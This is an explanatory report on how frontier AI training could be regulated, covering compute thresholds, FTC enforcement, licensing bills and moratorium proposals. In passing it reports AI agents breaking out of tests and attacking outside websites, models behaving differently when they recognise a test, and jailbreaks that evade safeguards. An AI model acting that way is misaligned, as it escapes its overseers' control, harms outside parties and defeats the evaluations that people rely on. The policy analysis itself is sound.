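# A Dedicated AI Regulator or a Moratorium on Frontier Training: Designs, Arguments and the Problem of Enforcement

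## How frontier models are trained, and what regulators propose to control

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write text and code, analyse images and carry out tasks on a computer, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job each. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are among the few companies that build frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, divides the dangers of these models into malicious use (such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons), malfunctions (including the loss of human control over an AI system) and wider social effects such as unemployment.

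Since 2023, lawmakers, researchers and AI executives have proposed two strong forms of control. One is a dedicated regulator. Some proposals model it on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive and anticompetitive business practices, and others on the bodies that license medicines or nuclear plants. The other is a moratorium (or pause), a binding, temporary halt to training more capable models. Either would have to apply to some stage of a model's development.

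### What goes into a frontier model

Developers need chips, data, algorithms and staff to train a frontier model. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar processors, which perform many simple calculations at once. Analysts often measure computing capacity, or "compute", in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip. The data is a huge collection of text, code and images, much of it from the internet. Workers and software remove duplicates and harmful material from it.

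Algorithms here are the code that sets a model's structure and training method. A better algorithm gets more capability out of the same chips and data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most current models, with about as much data and compute as they already had. Staff supply the ideas and run the process, although AI now does part of this work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic began to report how much of its research and development is done by AI.

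Training produces a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units with adjustable connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter, and a large model has hundreds of billions of these or more. Once training ends, the model is in effect a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run it.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

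Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and has it predict each one from those before it. Software measures the error in the predictions, called the loss, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but is not yet much use as an assistant.

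Developers then refine the base model. They may train it further on selected examples, such as a collection of medical images, and they apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model's attempts are scored and the model is adjusted towards those that scored well. The score may reflect human preferences or come from a program that checks the answer, which suits mathematics and coding. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes RL as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant.

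Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs, for instance when a person asks it to plan a trip. It used to take little compute compared with training, but newer "reasoning" models use much more because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that improvements had previously come mostly from larger pretraining runs, but since January 2025 had come increasingly from RL, other late-stage training and extra compute at inference. A rule that covers only pretraining would therefore leave out a growing part of what makes a model capable.

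### Counting the operations

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

For pretraining there is a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the factor of six. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 FLOP.

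The time needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP depends on the number of chips and how fully they are used. An H100 can in theory perform nearly 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, but in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. If utilisation is 40%, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 chips then performs 4 × 10^19 per second and finishes the run in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At 30% utilisation, the same cluster would need 39 days. With 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation, the run would take more than nine months.

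The 6ND estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, so total training compute is higher by an amount outsiders cannot easily work out.

Some governments have already written such numbers into rules as compute thresholds, the amounts above which a rule applies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives two examples. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a level that the cluster above would pass in three days. The US AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule of January 2025 that the Trump administration dropped a few months later, used 10^26 FLOP. Neither threshold will permanently separate frontier models from the rest, because methods improve. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than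 10^26 FLOP to train.

### Why rules take hold of the chips

A regulator could in principle try to control any of the four inputs, but most proposals focus on compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, calls training compute a useful proxy for a model's capabilities. Sastry and colleagues list four practical properties that make chips easier to govern than data, algorithms or people.

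Large-scale computing is detectable because it needs so much power, cooling and space. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws roughly 150 megawatts and needs matching cooling equipment, in buildings that can cover several football fields. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

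Unlike published algorithms, chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them, if necessary by cutting their power. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are countable too, with known speeds and memory sizes, while there is no comparable unit for a research team's talent.

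Few firms make advanced AI chips. When Sastry and colleagues published their paper, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones, and it depended on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands produced. Nvidia then had more than 90% of the market for data-center GPUs. A government that can influence these companies can influence who gets chips.

These are properties of the hardware, however, and a regulator mostly wants to know about the computation. Satellite images may show a data center but not whether its chips are training a model, running a finished one or doing something unrelated to AI. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the owner would have to monitor and report what the chips are doing, and that some facilities could be underground or inside other industrial buildings. They also note that methods for measuring a particular model's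 training compute are not fully standardized.

A large run also doesn't stand out much within a big company's total computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts OpenAI's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for a dozen clusters of the size in the example. Watching only the leading developers would leave many of the world's chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta at probably less than half of the global total.

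### Five ways to intervene in one training run

If a company is about to start a 10^26 FLOP training run on 100,000 rented H100s, the government's legal options depend on which of five approaches the legislature has chosen.

If the law provides only for punishment after harm, the company can start its training run without telling anyone. If the finished model later causes damage, victims can sue or an agency can bring a case. Much of product regulation works roughly this way. Sastry and colleagues argue that this approach would be inadequate for the most severe risks from AI. A copy of a trained model runs on relatively few chips, so authorities would struggle to find every copy, and thieves or hostile states that obtained one would have little reason to fear a fine. Harm could also begin inside the company, before any sale, if a model gained access to private code or to its own weights.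 The threat of liability may make the company more careful, but it gives officials no reason to examine the training run while it is under way.

Disclosure duties would also let the company start on Monday, provided it documents what it is doing. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, takes this approach. It would require model cards (standard descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A stricter version would require the company to notify the government before training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025) outlines a system in which the firm renting out the chips grants access only after checking that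 the developer has given notice.

Licensing forbids a company to train a model, release it, or both, until an authority approves. If training needs a licence, the company must submit its plans, and its chips stand idle if the agency has not answered by the planned start date. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle would cost $4.8 million a day, which gives the company a strong interest in a quick decision and the agency some bargaining power. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers would submit plans to it before development and need its final approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the bill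 as in effect a permit system, with the department's secretary free to decide what counts as "advanced" AI.

Pacing means slowing or staging development without stopping it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, an idea Kaplan has since discussed. A company could start training but would have to hold its model at the limit until the company could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone. Pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so such a limit would also need other measurements. Pachocki's plan relies on each company's own commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei calls for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. Amodei is the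 chief executive of Anthropic, which such a law would bind, and considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

A moratorium prevents a training run from starting, however good the company's safety plan. The Sanders–Casar bill would impose one on advanced AI until the new department has issued its rules, when licensing would take over. The bill would also ban superintelligence, with no planned end to the ban. It treats superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity.

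The approaches differ in what the government must know and when it must act. A court can deal with a harmful product after the event, even if nobody in government knew the company was training it. Licensing, compulsory pacing or a moratorium can work only if officials know that a run is planned or under way, can tell whether the rule covers it, and can stop it within the 29 days.

### Chronology

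- **2016:** The legal scholar Matthew Scherer proposes a US agency to certify the safety of AI systems.
- **22 March 2023:** An open letter from the Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- **16 May 2023:** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asks the US Senate for a licensing agency.
- **November 2023:** Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil publish a proposal for a treaty capping training compute.
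- **1 August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force.
- **4 June 2026:** Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have a draft bill out that would override state AI laws for three years, the subject of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- **23 July 2026:** Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- **September 2026:** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower gains in AI capabilities.
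- **23 September 2026:** Sanders and Casar present their bill.
- **29 September 2026:** President Trump and six AI companies sign a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) covers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
- **30 November 2026:** Amodei's outline for legislation appears, along with news of a training delay at Anthropic, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.
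- **4 December 2026:** Kaplan publishes Anthropic's record of pretraining loss.

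## The consumer-protection model: how the FTC works and what it could do about AI training

The FTC, which Congress created in 1914, covers most of the US economy but doesn't approve products in advance. It acts when it has reason to believe that a company has broken the law, usually section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A regulator modelled on the FTC would have broad standards, strong powers to investigate and the ability to issue orders, but it would mostly act after something had gone wrong. The agency has five seats, and its independence has been in doubt since President Trump removed two commissioners in March 2025.

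### Deception and unfairness

The FTC (2025) sets out both standards in an overview of its powers. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. "Material" means likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

Unfairness has three parts, and the agency must establish all of them:

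- The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC applied this test to AI in its 2023 case against Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain. Rite Aid's face-recognition cameras had wrongly matched customers with suspected shoplifters, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused those customers. The injury had already happened to identifiable people. Shoppers could not avoid it because Rite Aid had not told them about the cameras. The company had also done little to find out whether the system was accurate.

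### From a demand for information to a court order

The FTC can open an inquiry without suspecting wrongdoing. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order a company to file reports or answer specific questions about its business. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. In September 2025 it sent more orders to seven companies about companion chatbots.

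The agency could use section 6(b) to ask every frontier developer which training runs it plans, on how many chips and with what safety tests. Of the FTC's powers, this comes closest to a duty to notify, but it is slow to enforce. A company can petition the agency to narrow or cancel the order. If a company doesn't answer, the FTC must send a notice of default, and daily penalties begin only after a further 30 days, by which time the 29-day run in the earlier example would be over.

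If the agency suspects a violation, its consumer-protection staff issue a civil investigative demand. Reporters often call this a subpoena, but it is broader because the recipient may have to answer questions in writing as well as hand over documents and testify. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, so the company faces no immediate punishment.

The commissioners can then vote to issue a complaint. Most companies settle by signing a consent order, in which they accept conditions without admitting liability. The public has 30 days to comment before the Commission decides whether to make the order final. If a company contests the complaint, the case goes to an administrative law judge, then the full Commission, and finally a federal court of appeals, a process that can take years.

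In general the FTC cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It can seek penalties if the company breaks an existing order or a specific rule, or knowingly repeats a practice that the Commission has already condemned in a contested case against someone else. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation of an order counts separately. If a developer defied an order by continuing the 29-day run, and a court treated this as one continuing violation, the maximum penalty would be about $1.5 million, compared with about $139 million to rent the chips. The agency can count many more violations when many customers are affected, as in Facebook's $5 billion settlement in 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy order, but a model still in training has no customers.

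A court injunction would be a more serious obstacle for the developer. Section 13(b) lets the FTC go straight to federal court when it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" a law the agency enforces. The court can order the company to stop while the administrative case proceeds, and executives who ignore the order risk being held in contempt. The FTC can act before anyone is injured, but a federal appeals court held in *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019) that the violation must be ongoing or imminent. The FTC would also have to persuade the judge that the training run was probably illegal.

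For decades the agency also used section 13(b) to recover money. The Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender whom a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The justices held unanimously that the section's reference to a "permanent injunction" does not cover restitution or the surrender of profits. The FTC can still seek refunds, but it must either show that the company broke a specific rule or win its administrative case, wait for the appeals to end and then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The ruling did not affect the FTC's power to ask a judge to stop a company's conduct.

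Finally, the agency can write rules for a whole industry. A rule against unfair or deceptive practices must follow section 18 of the Act, which requires more than ordinary federal rulemaking. The FTC must have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent" and must offer interested parties an informal hearing, with limited rights to cross-examine. Even a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, which few people opposed, took from December 2021 to February 2024. Congress has also cut back the agency's powers in response to an ambitious proposal, a 1978 plan to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children, as Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts. The prevalence requirement is particularly awkward for frontier training, because only a handful of companies do it and it may not yet have injured anyone.

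### Orders to delete models

The FTC's most unusual remedy for AI is an order to destroy a model. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement because the company has to give up both the improperly obtained data and what it built with that data.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. According to the FTC's 2021 complaint, the company told users that it would apply face recognition only if they switched it on, but the feature was on by default for most of them. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum used some customers' photos to develop face-recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. The settlement required it to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with them, but did not impose a fine.

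The 2022 case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that the company had collected children's data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent, in breach of federal children's privacy law. Because this law carries penalties for a first offence, WW paid $1.5 million. It also had to destroy any models derived from the data.

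| Company | Year of action | FTC's allegation | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and kept deleted accounts' photos | Delete photos and the models built with them |
| WW/Kurbo | 2022 | Collected children's data without parental consent | $1.5 million penalty; delete data and derived models |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Used inaccurate face recognition on shoppers | Five-year ban on such surveillance; delete images and derived models |
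| DoNotPay | 2024 | Sold a "robot lawyer" without testing it against a human one | $193,000; notice to customers; no unsupported claims |
| Rytr | 2024 | Offered a tool that could write fake reviews | Ban on selling review-writing tools, which the FTC lifted in 2025 |
| Workado | 2025 | Advertised an AI-text detector as 98% accurate | Stop unsupported claims; notify customers |

Deletion would cost a frontier developer far more than most fines, since the developer would lose a model that had taken $139 million of chip time to produce. But the remedy depends on an earlier wrong. In the Everalbum and WW cases, that was how the company got its data, and in the Rite Aid case it was how the company used its system on customers. If a developer obtained its data lawfully, the danger of the resulting model would give the FTC no comparable ground for deletion. All three companies also settled, so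 these cases did not test how much a court would impose on a developer that contested the case.

### The 2023 complaint against OpenAI

On 30 March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington non-profit, asked the FTC to restrict a frontier model. The open letter calling for a six-month pause in training had appeared eight days earlier, and CAIDP's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed it, as NBC Boston reported. CAIDP's complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), instead addressed sales, which are easier to bring under a consumer-protection law. It asked the agency to "halt further commercial deployment of GPT by OpenAI", require independent assessment before future releases and begin writing rules for generative AI products.

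Much of CAIDP's evidence came from OpenAI's own documents on GPT-4, which acknowledged that the model could reproduce demeaning stereotypes and listed disinformation, weapons proliferation and cybersecurity among its dangers. CAIDP argued that OpenAI had released the product knowing of these risks and could not escape responsibility by telling business customers to display disclaimers. On children's safety, CAIDP cited a letter from Senator Michael Bennet about My AI, a chatbot on Snapchat. The chatbot had given researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl advice on lying to her parents about a trip with an adult man.

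The unfairness test first requires injury, and the complaint showed risks more clearly than it showed injury to GPT-4's users. To strengthen its case, CAIDP presented international AI principles endorsed by the United States as "established public policies". But the FTC Act, in a passage CAIDP quoted in a footnote, allows such policies only as supporting evidence, not as the primary basis for finding a practice unfair.

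The FTC confirmed that it had received the complaint but did not comment further. In July CAIDP filed a supplement protesting the silence. Three days later the Washington Post published a demand the agency had sent to OpenAI, with 49 multipart requests, according to CIO Dive. OpenAI had to describe the data behind each large language model it had developed since mid-2020 and its procedures for assessing risk. The inquiry covered privacy, data security and "risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm", as quoted in Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023). The agency asked these questions about training in order to find a consumer violation.

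It appears to have led to no public charges, and OpenAI continued to release models, including GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025. Italy's data-protection authority, which could suspend an activity before negotiating, had acted much faster. According to CIO Dive, it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data and lifted the restriction once the company gave users more control.

### Retreat and renewed pressure, 2025–2026

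Under the second Trump administration, the FTC at first narrowed its work on AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review earlier cases that might burden innovation. That December, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could turn a few words into a detailed product review. The previous leadership had treated the tool as a means of deceiving shoppers, but the new majority concluded that the complaint had not established a violation. Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman, had dissented from the original case, arguing that the mere possibility of fraudulent use does not make a general tool illegal. The same objection would apply to an attempt to stop a frontier model because criminals might use it.

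The agency kept pursuing false advertising. Holland & Knight (2026) call the result a "dual approach", in which the FTC brings fewer cases about what AI products can do but still acts against companies that misrepresent those capabilities. In the Workado case, for example, the FTC cited a test in which the company's AI-text detector was right only 53% of the time on general writing.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed to apply the deception standard to how developers shape a model's answers. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) traces the proposal to an executive order about developers who change outputs to satisfy state laws. Under the draft, a company that steers its system away from what users have asked for or reasonably expect, including accuracy, is probably deceiving them. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy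 Under State AI Laws* identifies Colorado's AI Act, which aims to prevent discriminatory effects, as one target. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) objected that complying with a state consumer-protection law is not deceptive and that the proposal would discourage companies from obeying one. The same words in section 5 can therefore support a case against a developer for having too few safeguards or the wrong kind, depending on who runs the agency.

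The FTC renewed its pressure on frontier developers after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests and attacked outside websites. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. The inquiry began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Two weeks after the confirmation, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify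 in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC can use these demands to collect evidence for a possible case about what the companies did and what they told the public, but the demands can't stop a training run.

### The unfairness test and a run that has harmed nobody

Suppose the 29-day run is on its tenth day. The FTC's staff believe the finished model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and they want a court to stop the training.

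The FTC would first look for deception. If a developer publicly promised to halt training when a model reached a certain danger level, then continued past that level, the promise may have misled customers. But the remedy would address the deception, not the training itself, so the company could openly withdraw the promise and continue. A developer that had never made such a promise would be in a stronger position.

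To prove unfairness, the staff would have to show that the training run is likely to cause substantial injury. Mass deaths are plainly substantial, so the argument would be about "likely". In a 2016 case against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patients' records, the Commission said a practice can qualify if the possible injury is large, even when its probability is low. That reading would suit catastrophic risks from AI well. But when LabMD asked a federal appeals court to suspend the order, the judges doubted that "likely" could include something with a low likelihood. If the staff put the chance of disaster at 1%, they would probably lose on this point. They would also have to explain how training would cause the injury, given that the company might never release the model or might add safeguards first.

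The FTC must show that people cannot reasonably avoid the injury. This would be fairly easy for a harm such as an engineered disease, because people who catch it cannot protect themselves by choosing a different chatbot. It would be harder for milder harms such as bad advice, because users can check an answer or stop using the product.

The agency would then have to show that benefits do not outweigh the injury. The company could cite the people who already use its models for work, study and medical questions, and the competition that a new model brings. The FTC would be comparing disputed estimates of a future disaster and of future benefits. Even if the expected harm were greater, a judge used to cases about concealed fees or exposed records would have little basis for measuring it.

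Past incidents strengthen the FTC's case somewhat. If a developer's agents have already broken into other companies' computers during testing, the FTC can argue that more such injuries are likely unless the developer isolates its systems properly. That argument would support an order about containment, but would only indirectly support one about training a larger model. The order would also have to be specific. In 2018 the appeals court threw out the LabMD order because it required a "reasonable" security programme without identifying any particular act the company had to stop, and an order to train models safely would have the same defect.

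### What a statute would have to change

Congress could avoid most of these difficulties by making the training itself the violation. The FTC already enforces several laws that forbid specific practices and treat a breach as an unfair or deceptive practice. Some of them, including the children's privacy law used against WW, also allow penalties for a first offence. A statute could forbid training runs above a stated size unless the developer first gives notice and completes certain tests. Agency lawyers would then have to prove that the run exceeded that size and that the notice or tests were missing, but not that disaster was likely.

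The FTC also has a system for reviewing large mergers in advance. Companies planning one must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. If officials want more information, they issue a "second request", which extends the wait until some time after the companies have complied. Completing the merger early is illegal even if it would not have hurt competition. A similar law for AI could require a developer to file its training plan and keep the chips idle, or use them for other work, until the waiting period ended. The cluster in the example costs $4.8 million a day, so developers would file early to avoid leaving it idle.

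Such a law would need larger penalties, since $53,088 a day is about 1% of the cluster's rental cost. It should also allow ordinary rulemaking, so that thresholds could change as training methods improve. And it would have to cover more kinds of developer, because the FTC Act reaches corporations that operate for their own profit or that of their members, which leaves out many non-profits and government laboratories.

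Two groups of senators have proposed new commissions instead. Senator Bennet introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act in 2022 and a revised version with Senator Peter Welch in 2023. It would create a five-member federal commission for online platforms, with the power to write rules, demand audits and impose extra duties on platforms it considers systemically important. The 2023 version extended the definition of a platform to services whose content comes mainly from algorithms, which would cover ChatGPT and similar products. In July 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a Digital Consumer Protection Commission to police competition, privacy and harmful design. The largest platforms would need a licence to operate, which the commission could revoke for repeated, serious misconduct.

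Congress passed neither bill. Both would give specialist staff more authority over AI products than the FTC has now, but their duties would apply mainly to services with users. A company could train a model for months and use it internally before offering the kind of service either bill was written to regulate. The Warren–Graham licence would cover running a dominant platform and would not require approval for each model.

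### Acting after harm or before it

Enforcement after the event has several advantages. By the time Rite Aid's case arose, the FTC knew which system had failed, whom it had hurt and what the company had neglected to test. An official who reviews a training plan knows none of this and may delay many harmless models. General standards can also apply to new technology. Congress added "unfair or deceptive" to the FTC Act in 1938, and the words now cover face recognition. Finally, the government does not have to design the companies' safety procedures.

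In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out the conditions under which liability after harm works. It is attractive when companies understand their risks better than officials do, as frontier developers often do. It is weaker when the company could not pay for the damage, or when victims might never manage to bring a case. Both problems arise with the worst outcomes from AI. No developer could compensate the victims of a pandemic, and investigators might be unable to establish which model had helped to cause it. Shavell also counted administrative costs, which tend to favour liability because the legal system spends nothing on the many activities that turn out harmless. But so few companies can carry out frontier training runs that reviewing each one would be much cheaper than regulating most industries.

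An FTC order also could not undo all the damage. Everalbum could delete its models because it held them. Sastry and colleagues raise the problem of copies of a frontier model spreading. Once that has happened, a deletion order would remove only the developer's own copy.

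## Approval before training or release: how a licensing agency would work

A licensing agency would act before there were any copies of a model to recover, and a company that went ahead without its permission would break the law even if nobody was harmed. Supporters often compare it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may be sold in the United States. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, traces calls for an "FDA for AI" back to 2017. It quotes Altman's 2023 proposal for an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", set tests a model must pass and have the power to take the licence away.

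Several proposals now contain parts of this scheme, but none covers every step of a full licensing system, from registering the company to withdrawing the model. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which assigns testing to the Department of Energy. In June 2026 Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). Amodei argued for it in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, using the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his model.

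### Registration and the training plan

The company in the earlier example wants to train a model with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 rented H100s. The agency first has to know that the company exists and can get that many chips. Under the Review Office bill, owners of data centers capable of 10^20 operations per second would have to report where those centers are. Reaching that capacity takes between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on the numerical precision of the operations counted. Chip sellers and cloud providers would collect names, locations and ownership details, but only from foreign customers. The Office would learn about an American company renting chips mainly from the company's own filings.

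The company may also dispute that the rule covers it. The EU AI Act puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. The extra duties then apply unless the developer persuades the Commission that the model doesn't warrant them. An American agency could do the same.

The agency would next ask for a training plan covering the size of the run, the sources of data (especially any detailed virology), the tasks used in reinforcement learning, the security around the weights and the points at which the company will stop to test. No one can reliably predict from the plan what the finished model will be able to do, so at this stage officials would mostly be judging the company's precautions. Developers can forecast pretraining loss from smaller runs, but that doesn't show whether the model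 could guide a novice through growing a virus.

If the agency is unsure about a company's precautions, a lot depends on whether the law lets the company proceed without a decision. Before a company first tests a new drug on people, it files its plan with the FDA and may start after 30 days unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". To sell the drug, it must wait for the FDA's approval, however long that takes. An AI agency could follow either rule, or license only part of a training run. It might allow the first 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes about nine days, and require test results before the company continues.

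Neither Senate bill requires approval at this point. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer's duties begin when it takes steps to start a training run. It must then give the Energy Department its code, training data and model weights on request, but the run can proceed. The Sanders–Casar bill goes further by requiring developers to submit their plans. The legislation Amodei outlined in November 2026 also goes further. As Parekh (2026) summarises it in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, companies would have to assess the risks each time a frontier model starts training or internal use, and the government could block internal training as well as release.

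### Tests during training and the wait before internal use

Engineers regularly save the partly trained model as a checkpoint, which testers can examine while the run continues. If the tests take five days, the company will complete another 17% of the 29-day run in the meantime. The results may also understate the model's abilities, because testers have to refine a copy of the base model before they can see what it can do, and an abbreviated refinement may miss abilities that the full process would bring out. When a result is worrying but unclear, the agency can order the company to stop at the checkpoint and resume later. Pausing is technically simple, and the main loss is chip time.

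Once training ends, the company can use the model for its own research. Both Senate bills define deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so neither would forbid this internal use. Amodei's November plan proposes a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help build its successor. He recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during the waiting period.

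The length of the wait makes a large difference. If a company finished a frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of capability research for 12% of the cycle, and a 90-day wait for 75%. Researchers could keep using the previous model, so progress would slow rather than stop. The evaluator METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, which gives some idea of how much speed could be lost.

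To apply the rule, officials would need to know which model each research team is using and for what. They would also have to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable. The company would usually prefer a narrow reading of that word, so the law could impose the wait on every new frontier model unless tests show that the improvement is small.

### What tests of a finished model can establish

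Under the Review Office bill, the Office would design an evaluation that companies run themselves. The evaluation would cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and the Office could not require tests for anything else, including loss of control. The Office would set a "baseline risk", meaning a person's ability to create such a threat without a covered model, and the evaluation would measure how much the new model increases it.

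This baseline would rise over time because it includes help from models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. As those models improve, a new model adds less to the baseline and passes more easily, even though the total danger has grown.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has government testers imitate determined attackers. They would use methods at least as strong as real jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and expert "red teams" that look for ways to make it misbehave. Suppose such a team makes 3,000 attempts to obtain forbidden help and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the probability of seeing no successes is

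(1 − p)^3000

This stays above 5% as long as p is below about 1 in 1,000. The team can rule out a success rate much higher than that, but not a lower one. If attackers made 100,000 attempts a day, about 100 would succeed at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Attackers also invent methods that the testers didn't try, and models can behave differently when they recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that this had become more common.

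China's rules show that a government can set pass marks for some kinds of chatbot output. Companies must register public chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under a 2024 technical standard, a chatbot must acceptably answer at least 90% of the questions sampled from a bank of 2,000 or more, and refuse at least 95% of a set it should decline. These tests deal largely with political and social content, which an examiner can judge by reading the answer. But to judge whether instructions for making a pathogen would work, somebody has to try them or a safe substitute.

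### How different rules treat the same uncertain result

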